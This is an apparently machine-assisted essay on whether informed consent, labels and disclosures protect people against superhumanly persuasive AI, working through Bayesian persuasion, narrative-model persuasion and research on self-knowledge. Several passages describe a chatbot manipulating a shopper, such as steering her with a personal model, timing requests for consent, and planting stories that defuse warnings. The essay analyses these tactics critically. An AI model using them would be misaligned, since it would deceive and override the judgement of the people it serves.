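# Consent and notice as protection against superhumanly persuasive AI

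## What do consent and notice safeguards ask of a person?

Much of people's protection against unwanted influence works by telling them about the influence and letting them decide. A surgeon explains an operation and asks for a signature. A website posts a privacy policy, and a magazine marks an article as paid content. Informed consent is permission from a competent person who has learned the relevant facts, understands them and is free to refuse. A notice is any message that informs people of an influence on them, such as a label, a warning or a disclosure. Because both leave the decision to the person, both could work less well if AI systems reach superhuman persuasion, meaning persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the best human persuaders across many settings.

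Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which vacuum cleaner to buy. The chatbot recommends one model and gives reasons, and a small "Sponsored" label appears under the reply because the manufacturer paid for the placement. That label is a notice. So is the line at the top of the window reading "You are chatting with an AI", which some laws now require. This line is an identity disclosure, since it identifies only what she is talking to. An intent disclosure would reveal what the operator has instructed the chatbot to make her believe or do, such as prefer this manufacturer to a cheaper rival. The chatbot may also hold a personal model of her, which is whatever it has inferred about her and uses to predict her choices. It might include that she has a dog, worries about allergies and usually buys the second-cheapest option. When she opened her account, she clicked "I agree" on terms that permit all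 this, and a switch somewhere in the settings turns personalised recommendations off.

How well a consent or notice safeguard protects a person depends on what she does with it. A structural safeguard protects her even if she cannot judge the recommendation at all. Examples are a ban on paid recommendations and a compulsory one-day wait before an order goes through.

### The elements of informed consent

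Bioethicists have analysed consent in the most detail. Beauchamp and Faden (1995) report in *Informed Consent* that bioethicists usually divide it into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence to decide, and the consent itself. Beauchamp and Faden prefer a longer list, which adds a professional's recommendation and splits the consent into a decision and an authorisation. Authorisation means that patients knowingly give someone else permission to proceed, which takes more than going along with what a doctor proposes.

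Beauchamp and Faden argue that even the longer list names the parts of consent without defining it, because people use the term for two different things. One is an autonomous authorisation, which a person gives intentionally, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. The other is any approval that satisfies an institution's rules, typically a signed form. A thoughtful minor can authorise treatment autonomously without giving legally valid consent, while an adult who signs without reading may give valid consent but authorise very little. For autonomous authorisation, Beauchamp and Faden require that the agreement not be under the control of influences that "engineer the outcome", a condition that bears directly on persuasive machines.

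Medical practice has often fallen short of informed consent. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey in which only 26 percent of American physicians connected informed consent with a patient's giving permission, and only 9 percent with the patient's making a choice. Most seem to have thought it meant explaining things. Explaining does not guarantee understanding, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out. Many participants in placebo-controlled trials do not understand that they might not receive the treatment under study, or that the trial aims at general knowledge and not necessarily at their own recovery. A form that lists every serious risk can also be so long that it hinders understanding.

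### Notice and choice, the cheaper version

Consumer and privacy law relies on a thinner arrangement called "notice and choice" or "notice and consent". *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (Susser 2019) traces its American form to five principles that a government committee drew up in 1973, when federal agencies were moving their records onto computers. The principles said that people should be able to find out what a record contained, correct it, and block its use for a new purpose without their consent. They also put duties on the record-keepers, who could not run secret systems and had to keep data reliable and prevent its misuse. When the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, issued its own version in 2000, it recommended notice, choice, access and security, and dropped most of the limits on what a company could do with the data. The result, Susser says, is that businesses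 may do what they like with user information as long as they say so and users choose to proceed.

Consent and notice safeguards appeal to regulators because an agency need not decide which practices are acceptable. It checks that a company follows its own policy. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) places this approach within a wider shift in American law since the 1970s from mandates and penalties to lighter rules that preserve choice, and notes that the Clinton administration explicitly wanted a market-oriented, non-regulatory approach to online commerce.

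Notice and choice keeps the disclosure element of medical consent but weakens the others. It presumes competence and understanding without checking for them, treats the option of leaving the site as proof of voluntariness, and accepts a click as authorisation. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, sets a stricter test, though it also leaves the decision to the person. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and a company may not infer it from silence.

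### Detect, judge, refuse

All these arrangements require the person to detect the influence, judge it, and be able to refuse it. Disclosure is meant to help her detect it. Judging it takes understanding and competence. If she can't refuse it, her agreement isn't voluntary and hardly counts as authorisation. What these requirements involve varies with the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Detect | Judge | Refuse |
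|---|---|---|---|
| Consent form for a drug trial | See that the doctor who suggests the trial also runs it | Weigh the risks, and grasp that she may receive a placebo | Decline without fearing for her care |
| AI label on a chatbot | See the label and keep it in mind as the conversation goes on | Work out which claims deserve less trust, and how much less | Set the advice aside |
| Terms of service | Find the clause that matters | Foresee what the company will do with her data | Do without the service |
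| Opt-out | Learn that a default exists and where the switch is | Estimate what the default costs her | Change the setting, company by company |

Terms of service tend to fail because people don't notice what they are agreeing to. Levinson and Pozen cite an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch in which people registered for a fake social network whose terms took their firstborn child as payment, and 98 percent missed the clause. People who do notice a bad clause often have no good alternative. Susser gives the example of a grandparent who must accept a social network's privacy policy or stop seeing pictures of the grandchildren.

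An opt-out goes further and treats inaction as agreement. Defenders call this presumed consent and think it respects people as long as opting out is easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records critics who call it a fiction, since someone who does nothing may not know they could opt out. Even people who do know have to change many settings at many companies. *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, an article by the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, compares a person who relies on such rights to someone with a dagger facing an army.

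Refusing works differently with an AI label than with a form or a contract, which a person can refuse by not signing or by closing the page. Once she has read a persuasive argument, she can refuse it only by remaining unmoved, or by being moved only as far as the argument deserves. Her power to refuse labeled persuasive content therefore depends almost entirely on how well she can judge it. The buyer learns from the "Sponsored" label that money changed hands, but she still has to work out whether the claim about the filter is true, why the reply dwelt on allergies, and what she would have chosen otherwise.

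### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Much of what she has to judge is whether the influence is fair. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses persuasion as the umbrella term for influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person can, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which works through threats and other "irresistible incentives". The paper distinguishes two kinds of persuasive AI output. Rationally persuasive output offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants false beliefs.

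If the chatbot compares noise levels accurately, it is using rational persuasion. If it says only two machines are left when the warehouse is full, it is deceiving her. If it keeps bringing up her child's asthma because she buys quickly when frightened, it is manipulating her, even if everything it says is true. Real conversations mix these methods. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. They add that rational persuasion can also do harm when the listener lacks an important fact. For example, someone may follow sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy.

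Writers distinguish persuasion from manipulation in different ways. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) reserve the word "persuasion" for openly offering reasons, and define manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. They emphasize concealment because people who know that someone is trying to influence them can allow for it when they decide. This is probably the best theoretical case for labels, since revealing the influence makes it one more consideration that the person can weigh.

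A notice may reveal too little to stop an influence from being hidden. Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden when people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. A buyer may know that the manufacturer paid for the message without realising that the order of the arguments, or the mention of asthma, moved her. El-Sayed and colleagues note that some philosophers dispute whether manipulation has to be covert, and they leave that requirement out of their own definition of manipulative output. It seems safer to define manipulation broadly, as influence that works by deceiving people, hiding its purpose or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. On that definition, a labelled message can still be manipulative. Persuasion remains a neutral word for changing what someone believes or does through communication,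 by fair means or not.

### The case against notices before AI

Well before chatbots could argue, scholars had concluded that notice and choice was failing. Solove (2012) argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that the law had given individuals a job they could not do. Too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each one separately. Much of the harm also comes from combining data over time, so a person deciding whether to reveal one harmless-looking fact cannot know what it will later help to expose. Susser reports a 2008 estimate that an average person would need 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy they encounter online, not counting the time needed to understand them.

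Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, made the broadest attack, against any rule that compels one party to give another a standard package of information. They searched the statutes of three American states and found several hundred such rules, covering lenders, hospitals, pawnshops and dog breeders. One Illinois provision requires lenders to explain how they calculate unearned finance charges under the "Rule of 78ths", in language that few borrowers could follow. The empirical studies they surveyed mostly found that disclosures neither informed people nor improved their decisions. They argued that the technique inherently fails because it misjudges how people live and make decisions, and because it requires lawmakers, disclosers and readers each to do a long series of unlikely things well. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote more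 bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed".

That last claim goes further than the evidence. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replied that the attack overreaches and ignores many cases in which mandatory disclosure does seem to work. Susser accepts nearly all the criticism of consent but thinks notices are worth keeping. Because consent usually waives a right, people need to understand the choice deeply, whereas a notice that only has to make them somewhat better informed can be much shorter and simpler. In a more recent summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Dan Solove on Privacy Regulation* (2024), Solove describes privacy consent as mostly fictitious and proposes that the law give it less power and back it up with duties on the organisations that use the data.

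Most of the faults on this list are matters of degree in length, number, vocabulary or timing, so better design can reduce them, at least in principle. The annual percentage rate on a loan, for example, combines interest and fees into one figure, so a borrower comparing two loans only has to see which number is smaller. The problem Solove raises about combined data is harder to fix through design, because when the person decides, nobody knows how the data will later be used. It comes closest to the problem that persuasive AI raises, but even there the person lacks information about the world, which she could use if she had it.

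A persuader far better than any human would leave her with a different problem. Suppose the vacuum-cleaner label is short and prominent, she reads and understands it, and a dozen other shops are a click away, so that every complaint above has been met. If the chatbot has still picked the facts, order and tone that its personal model predicts will move her, she knows it is influencing her but cannot tell which of her reasons she would still hold without it. A longer or clearer notice would not help. The operator might add, for example, that buyers who use the chatbot choose the sponsored vacuum cleaner twice as often as buyers who do not. That would be worth knowing, but it is an average over many buyers, and she could not tell from it whether the chatbot changed her choice.

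## Why might a superhuman persuader defeat notice and consent?

The buyer's difficulty is one instance of a general argument against relying on notice and consent. The argument has four premises.

1. A notice or a request for consent protects a person only if it leaves her able to detect an influence, judge it and refuse it.
2. Some AI systems will persuade better than the best human persuaders and predict people's responses better than people predict their own.
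3. A person cannot judge how such a system is influencing her, even after reading a true and clear notice.
4. No improvement in the notice would give her that ability.

The conclusion is that notice and consent collapse as protections against such systems, and that people must rely on structural safeguards instead.

This collapse argument depends mostly on its premise about judgement, because someone can be outmatched by a persuader and still be able to judge what it says. A chess player who loses every game to a computer can check that its moves are legal, and a buyer who could never out-argue the chatbot can look up the price of the vacuum cleaner. A system might also be superhumanly persuasive because it knows more than anyone else and explains it well, and a buyer who changes her mind for that reason has lost nothing. The argument therefore matters only if the system can persuade her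 whether or not what it says is true, so that it could also talk her into a purchase that is bad for her.

### Where the argument comes from

Scholars first worried about advertisers. In a 2014 article quoted by Susser and colleagues, the law professor Ryan Calo predicted that digital commerce would let firms find out where each individual consumer fails to look after their own interests, and take advantage of it. He called this "digital market manipulation", which *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) sums up as personalising what consumers experience in order to exploit their cognitive biases. Sellers had long exploited biases that most shoppers share, for example by showing everyone a price of $9.99, but Calo was concerned with weaknesses that a firm discovers in an individual shopper.

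In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung extended the idea from advertisements to the design of choices. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the term, is a change in how options are laid out that steers people towards one of them, such as putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. The cafeteria has to use one layout for everybody, but in what Yeung called "hypernudging", software keeps adjusting the layout to each person as new data about them arrives. She doubted that notice and consent could make this legitimate.

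Susser and colleagues argue that such methods may harm people even when nobody loses money, because a hidden influence keeps people from deciding for reasons they recognise as their own. On their account, manipulation has to stay hidden to succeed, so someone who tries to guilt-trip a friend and gets noticed has only attempted it. The collapse argument is based on the same account of the harm, but its conclusion is that exposing an influence is not enough to stop it from working.

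Cohen (2023) argues directly against transparency and consent in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of an early draft of the EU's AI Act. Cohen argues that machine learning can reveal weaknesses specific to one person, or to one person at a particular moment, such as a lapse of attention when she is tired. In a pitch document that leaked in 2017, Facebook's Australian office advertised its ability to infer when young users felt stressed or anxious, although the company denied targeting people on that basis. Legal standards such as the "average consumer" leave out the individual quirks that a personalised system exploits. Withholding data protects a person only partly, because a system can infer what is missing from data about similar people.

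Cohen also points to a loss of collective scrutiny. Journalists have explained the $9.99 trick, so many shoppers now recognise it. Nobody else sees the conversation in which the chatbot keeps returning to asthma, so reporters and friends can't warn the user about it. The chatbot also does not get tired or discouraged, so it can continue for as long as it takes. Cohen concludes that rules built on transparency and consent rely on people to do more against such a system than the vast majority can.

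Most of this work concerned systems that select what people see. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) looked at systems that hold conversations and gave reasons why they might outdo human persuaders. A system can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, much as a politician might pick from the drafts of a team of speechwriters. It can remind a patient to exercise as often as reminders help, while a doctor might wait months for the next visit, and it can adjust the message based on what worked on other patients. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) identifies the computing resources, natural or artificial, used to produce a persuasive message as a key driver of the cost of persuasion. If that is right, cheaper computing should make persuasion cheaper.

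Burtell and Woodside also list disadvantages for AI persuaders. An AI system has no body language and has never tasted the food at a restaurant it recommends, and people may distrust it because they distrust the company or government behind it. Chatbots that speak aloud have since removed some of the disadvantage. On labels, Burtell and Woodside say only that people may still be persuaded by an AI system when they know it is not human. They also expect AI output to become harder for people to verify as systems grow more capable. People might then have to trust the way developers trained a system, or trust another AI to check it. Burtell and Woodside warn that if machines came to hold most of society's persuasive power, human beliefs might end up following those of the machines, or of the few people who run them.

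These works give good reasons to take superhuman persuasion seriously, but much less reason to think that people who know they are outmatched could not judge what they hear. Cohen does not claim that they couldn't. She grants that notices will sometimes help a small minority resist, and she thinks people who want an app to help them drink less should be free to consent to its techniques.

### Three versions of the argument

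The collapse argument is really three arguments, and each depends on different facts.

One possibility is that the person reads the notice and still does not detect the influence. Cohen uses the philosopher Radim Bělohrad's distinction between hiding the content of a message and hiding the intent behind it. An image that flashes on a screen for a millisecond has hidden content, while a tobacco company that pays influencers to show its products hides only its intent, since viewers can see the cigarettes. The "Sponsored" label reveals an intent to sell, but not the intent behind the mention of asthma.

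Undetected influence would defeat notices in general only if no practicable notice could reveal it. That might be so if the operator does not know about it either. Cheong argues that AI systems can influence people covertly without anyone intending it, as a by-product of their training data and design, so the operator would have no intent to disclose. Where someone does know about the influence, the obvious remedy is a more revealing notice. A researcher who compares thousands of conversations might also find a pattern that no single buyer could see. Undetected influence is therefore a weak reason to think that notices must fail, but a fairly strong reason to think that current notices reveal too little.

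The argument is harder for defenders of notices to answer if the notice works as intended and the buyer still cannot tell the chatbot's good reasons from its bad ones. This requires that sound and unsound reasons look alike to her and that she has no practical way to check them independently. How often both are true depends on the subject. She can look up a vacuum cleaner's noise level, but not whether a change of career would make her happier. She could discount everything the chatbot says, but then she would lose its good advice along with the bad, and the better its advice usually is, the more she would lose.

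The last version concerns consent more than notice. A system that can persuade someone to buy a vacuum cleaner can presumably also persuade her to agree to more persuasion. Suppose that after helping her through a family quarrel for twenty minutes, the chatbot asks to remember the conversation so that it can support her better. She sincerely agrees, but the system has chosen the moment, the wording and the mood in which she answers.

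For this version, the system's influence would have to reach her before she decides and settle her answer in a way that spoils the authorisation. Merely causing her consent isn't enough, because a surgeon who explains why an operation is necessary also causes the patient to agree, and nobody considers that consent flawed. Beauchamp and Faden exclude consent whose outcome others have engineered. Cheong thinks conversational AI is well placed to influence people before they decide, because they use it to think aloud, and it can influence thoughts before they are fully formed. In one experiment that Cheong cites, more than 1,500 people wrote about the effects of social media on society, some of them with a writing assistant that researchers had biased for or against social media. Although the assistant ran on GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's, its suggestions changed both what people wrote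 and the attitudes they expressed afterwards.

The timing requirement limits how much consent this version of the objection can undermine. Cohen proposes that an app should ask people to agree to each technique it will use, for a goal they have chosen, and that signing up should take a little effort so that they stop to think. If they answer on a plain form before the system has said anything to them, the system has not produced their consent. The objection is much stronger against renewals, upgrades and new permissions people grant after months of conversation. Philosophers disagree about whether consent can be valid when the person could not have judged the influence.

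### What a perfect reasoner can and cannot prevent

In the version where people detect an influence but cannot judge it, the problem is a weakness in human reasoning. In economics, *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows precisely how a person without that weakness would fare in one simple case.

A judge must either convict or acquit each defendant, and she cares only about being right. She and the prosecutor both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, guilty or not. The law requires him to report the full result of his investigation honestly, but he designs the investigation, deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows exactly how he designed it, and that he did so to get as many convictions as possible.

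With no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone, since each defendant is more likely innocent than guilty. With an investigation that was always accurate, she would convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor does better with a deliberately blurred investigation, which reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, the 30 guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent then receive a "guilty" report, and the other 40 receive an "innocent" report.

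When the judge sees a "guilty" report, she works out the chance that it is correct:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

When guilt and innocence are equally likely, the judge has no reason to prefer either verdict, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor wants. (This assumption barely affects the result, because she would prefer to convict if he made the investigation very slightly more informative.) She therefore convicts 60 defendants in 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

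The prosecutor has now reached his limit. If *x* is the share of innocent defendants who receive a "guilty" report, the judge's belief that a defendant is guilty after such a report is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*). This is at least 0.5 only if *x* is at most 3/7. If he raised *x* any further, "guilty" reports would no longer convince her to convict, and she would acquit everyone.

She gets 70 verdicts right by convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would have got the same number right by ignoring the evidence and acquitting everyone. She learned a good deal from the investigation, but it didn't improve her record. After an "innocent" report she acquits, as she would have done anyway, and after a "guilty" report she would be right just as often by tossing a coin. Her mistakes do fall on different people, because she now punishes 30 innocent defendants instead of freeing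 30 guilty ones.

The judge can make more mistakes if she doesn't know how the prosecutor investigates. If she wrongly believes that his reports are always accurate, he can choose an investigation that reports "guilty" for everyone. She then convicts all 100 defendants, and only 30 of the verdicts are right. A smaller misunderstanding also leads to more wrong verdicts. If she thinks that 3/7 of innocent defendants receive a "guilty" report when the real share is 6/7, she convicts 90 defendants, and only 40 of her 100 verdicts are right.

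| What the prosecutor does | What the judge believes | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing | Each defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty | 0 | 70 |
| Always reveals the truth | The reports are accurate | 30 | 100 |
| Reports "guilty" for all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent | She knows this rule | 60 | 70 |
| Reports "guilty" for all the guilty and 6/7 of the innocent | She thinks the share is 3/7 | 90 | 40 |
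| Reports "guilty" for everyone | She thinks the reports are accurate | 100 | 30 |

A perfect reasoner who knows the prosecutor's reporting rule does at least as well on average as she would without the reports, because she can ignore any report that wouldn't help her. But the prosecutor can still steer her, and gets twice as many convictions as the truth would justify. This gives some support to notices as a way to prevent bad decisions, but less to notices as a way to keep people's decisions their own.

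A judge who keeps using the prosecutor's reports has no such guarantee if she knows only that he exists, or even that he wants convictions. She is safe if she ignores every report, but then she also ignores an honest prosecutor, whose reports would have raised her correct verdicts from 70 to 100.

An identity disclosure leaves the vacuum-cleaner buyer in a similar position, because she knows that there is a persuader but has to guess its rule. An intent disclosure would help by adding the persuader's goal, but she still wouldn't know the rule. To know as much as the judge, she would need a notice such as "This chatbot recommends the sponsored model to every buyer for whom it is the best choice, and to three in seven of the others." If she also knew that the sponsored model is the best choice for three buyers in ten, she could work out that, when the chatbot recommends it, there is an even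 chance that it is the best choice for her.

Some institutions do make such rules public. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention drug trials, whose designs researchers must register before enrolling anyone. A chatbot's operator would find this harder. Training produced the chatbot's behaviour, so the operator may never have written down a rule, and a system with a personal model of each buyer may in effect follow a different rule for each one.

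One result in the paper weakens the collapse argument. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no way of communicating would win the prosecutor convictions in more than 60 percent of cases, so a superhuman prosecutor facing this judge could do no better than a competent human one. This ceiling equals the prior chance of guilt divided by the level of belief at which the judge is willing to convict, here 0.3 / 0.5. If only 10 percent of defendants were guilty, the prosecutor could win at most 20 convictions in 100. If 30 percent were guilty but the judge insisted on being 90 percent sure, the prosecutor could win about 33. Any power that a superhuman persuader has beyond this must come from people who do not know its rule or do not reason perfectly.

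The ceiling also depends on the choice being all or nothing. The judge must either convict or acquit, so the prosecutor can add innocent defendants to the "guilty" reports without changing her verdict until the probability she assigns to guilt falls to 0.5. Buying, voting and clicking "I agree" are also all-or-nothing choices. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the persuader's gain may become very small when people can adjust their response in small steps.

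The judge has unusual advantages because the theory assumes people who "understand how information is generated and react to information in a rational" way (Kamenica, 2019) and a persuader who cannot lie. In the forum post *Bayesian Persuasion?*, the economist Tadepalli (2022) suggested that the model might help people think about learning from persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that the model takes truthfulness for granted, and that getting an AI to tell the truth is the much bigger challenge. Charlie Steiner added that a real AI system might get the judge to do something other than reason correctly from the evidence. Both objections are fair, and both mean that ordinary people are worse protected than the judge.

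### When the persuader supplies the interpretation

The judge also has the advantage of already knowing what each report means, so the prosecutor can influence her only through the facts that reach her. Much real persuasion leaves the facts alone and tells people how to interpret them. For example, an estate agent says that houses in the area are expensive because of the schools, or a trader looks at a rising market and says that this time is different. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) gives the standard economic account of this kind of persuasion.

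In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's account, a persuader and a listener look at the same data, and the persuader proposes a "model", meaning an explanation of how the data came about. The listener compares it with the explanation she already has, adopts whichever makes the data more likely given her prior beliefs, and reasons correctly from it. This is a respectable way to choose, and statisticians compare hypotheses in much the same way, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that it can lead her to reject the truth.

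In the main example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, the investor considers every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. If the entrepreneur's chance of success has stayed the same throughout, the standard estimate adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, which gives (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57 percent, for the next company. To raise this figure, the entrepreneur says that something changed after the second company, so only the last three count. The estimate then becomes (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80 percent.

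The investor checks both stories against the record. If the chance of success never changed, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is 1/60, or about 1.7 percent. If it changed after the second company, the probability is 1/3 for the two failures times 1/4 for the three successes, or 1/12, about 8.3 percent. The record is five times as likely under the false story, so the investor believes it. The entrepreneur has not lied about the record or concealed any of it, and the investor may know that the entrepreneur wants the money.

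False stories beat the truth most easily when outcomes depend heavily on chance, as in financial markets, because a random record rarely looks like what anyone would have predicted. More information does not always help the audience. For example, a longer track record gives an entrepreneur more points at which to claim that everything changed. This weakens the case that longer notices protect people better, although facts that allow only one reading do limit how a persuader can interpret the rest.

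Persuaders of this kind cannot make people believe anything they like. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe a broker who wants a client, Pat, to buy into a fund that did well last year. Pat thinks that 20 percent of funds are good, and that good funds have a strong year 75 percent of the time and bad ones 25 percent of the time. That means 35 percent of all funds have a strong year, and this one has a 43 percent chance of being good. Pat will invest only if that chance is at least 50 percent.

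Suppose the broker claims that only good funds have a strong year. Then just 20 percent of funds would have one, which explains last year's result worse than Pat's own view does, so Pat rejects the claim as too good to be true. If the broker instead says that every good fund has a strong year and so do 18.75 percent of bad ones, the story fits exactly as well as Pat's own. It raises the chance that the fund is good to 57 percent, and Pat invests. The more an explanation would change someone's mind, the worse it has to fit what they already believe, so a skilled persuader looks for one that shifts their beliefs just enough to change their decision.

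Neither of the obvious defences works reliably in this theory. One is to tell people the truth alongside the persuader's story, but the investor already had the true explanation and dropped it because it fitted the data less well. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that requiring sellers to show people the correct model, as with the warning that past performance does not predict future returns, is often not enough. The other defence is for sceptical listeners to demand a better fit from persuaders who have something to gain. They would then tend to respond less to all data, including data that should change their minds, and misleading stories could still succeed. Schwartzstein and Sunderam say that scepticism may even backfire.

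Some of these results depend on the strong assumptions that listeners cannot invent their own explanations and do not consider that the persuader chose a story after seeing the data. Someone who asked how many other stories the entrepreneur could have told would be harder to fool. People probably vary a good deal in how often they ask this.

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested the theory with human advisers and investors. Each investor saw ten years of successes and failures from an imaginary company that had changed its chief executive once. The investor then estimated the company's chance of success under the current chief executive. An adviser suggested when the change had happened and how well the company had done before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. Investors did not know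 which kind of adviser they had.

The advisers moved investors' estimates in the direction they were paid to, even when everyone knew that the advisers had no extra information. Those who wanted a high estimate for the current chief executive tended to claim a lower success rate for the previous one, apparently because this made their story fit the record better. When investors in one round chose between an adviser's story and the true process that had generated the data, they picked the adviser's story 49 percent of the time. Barron and Fries also tested three ways to protect investors, including telling them the adviser's incentives, but none moved the average investor closer to the truth.

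Ten yearly results are weak evidence, and an invented story can easily fit them better than the truth, so a careful statistician would also have chosen wrongly in many cases. The 49 percent therefore does not show that investors were careless, and it is more relevant to notices because advice to think harder would not have helped much. The study tested only one type of task, however, and investors had little information and no way to look anything up. Because the advisers were ordinary participants, the result also shows that people can fail to judge an influence that is far from superhuman.

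An AI system could do the same thing with far more stories to choose from. The entrepreneur can divide five results in only a few places. A system that can generate and compare thousands of explanations is more likely to find one that fits the facts, fits what the listener already believes and leads her to the conclusion its operator wants. It could also prepare her for facts she has not yet seen. Aina's *Tailored Stories* extends the theory to persuaders who supply interpretations before they know what the listener will observe. For example, a chatbot might mention early in a conversation that lawyers insist on warning labels for all AI advice, however good it is. When the buyer later sees the warning, she already has an explanation that gives her no reason to be careful.

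In this theory, competition between persuaders can make people hard to steer, but it can also stop them from learning anything from the evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that if a prosecutor and a defence lawyer interpret the same evidence, and that evidence is open to any reading, jurors reach the verdict they would have reached without it. This happens because each side can defeat the other's story with one closer to what the jurors already think.

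A chatbot that talks to one person in private usually faces no such opponent, and it doesn't need a story that works on everyone. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give examples in which two people start from different beliefs, and a persuader can win over both with separate private messages but not with any single public one. One buyer may accept that a cheap vacuum cleaner is a false economy, while another would find that absurd but readily believe that the expensive brand has got worse. How well the chatbot can choose between such stories depends on how accurately it models what each buyer already believes.

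## Do AI systems know people better than people know themselves?

The collapse argument assumes that AI systems will predict people's responses better than people predict their own, which requires more than an accurate personal model. Better prediction could mean several things. The chatbot might predict how the buyer would answer a survey about vacuum cleaners, or whether she will buy one. It might infer something she has not told it, or does not know, such as that she overspends when she is lonely. Or it might work out which of two messages would persuade her more. Only this last ability is enough by itself to make a system more persuasive, and a system could be good at all the others without it.

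### What people get wrong about themselves

People are often mistaken about why they do things. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own studies, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

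Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause. An outsider's explanation is therefore no more reliable, and a friend watching the shopper would also have said that she liked the knit. The researchers could tell otherwise only because they had compared many shoppers. A company can make the same kind of comparison using records of its chatbot's conversations. It doesn't need to know anything about the individual buyer to discover that the order of the options matters.

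People can also defend choices they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some rounds the experimenter used sleight of hand to pass them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for the choice, sometimes citing details found only in the photograph they had rejected. A preference between two strangers' faces is weak, but Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) found the same "choice blindness" with moral opinions. They secretly reversed some of the statements on a survey that people had just filled in, and 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view.

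People know some of their own traits better than others. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire compared 165 people's ratings of their own personality with ratings by friends and strangers, and checked all of them against tests and behaviour in a laboratory. People were the best judges of their own anxiety. Their friends judged traits related to intellect better, and all three groups did about equally well on traits such as talkativeness. Vazire argues that people have private access to their feelings but find it hard to be objective about qualities they badly want to have.

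The same wish to look good distorts people's predictions of what they will do. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students whether they would buy a flower at an upcoming charity sale. Eighty-three percent said they would, and they expected 56 percent of other students to. Forty-three percent bought one. The students would have predicted better by treating themselves as average, as any forecasting system does by default.

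So an AI system would not need to understand a person very deeply to predict some things about her better than she can. However, none of these experiments involved AI, and they don't show whether a system can go beyond averages and predict what is particular to her.

### Predicting a person's answers

The best-known early evidence comes from Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell (2015), who trained a model to predict people's scores on a personality questionnaire from the Facebook pages they had "liked". Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the scores, compared with 0.49 for judgements by friends and relatives, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The scores came from people's own descriptions of themselves, so this comparison could not show that the model knew people better than they knew themselves, although many reports said it did. The researchers also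 tested some outcomes outside the questionnaire, such as drug use, and for a few of them the model predicted better than people's own personality scores did.

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than a thousand Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer survey questions as each interviewee would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion poll, the model's answers matched the interviewees' about 69 percent of the time. When the interviewees retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers as before only 81 percent of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and reported the result, 85 percent, as the model's accuracy.

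The researchers had a good reason for the division. Someone who wavers between "agree" and "neutral" will give different answers on different days, and it would be unfair to count that wavering against a model. But the two-week figure measures how consistent people are, not how well they know themselves. To measure self-knowledge, the researchers would have had to ask people to predict their own later answers or actions. Consistency also isn't strictly an upper limit on a model's accuracy. If a woman answers "yes" on 80 percent of days and "no" on the rest, her answers on two random days match 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always predicts "yes" is right 80 percent of the time, although she could make the same prediction herself.

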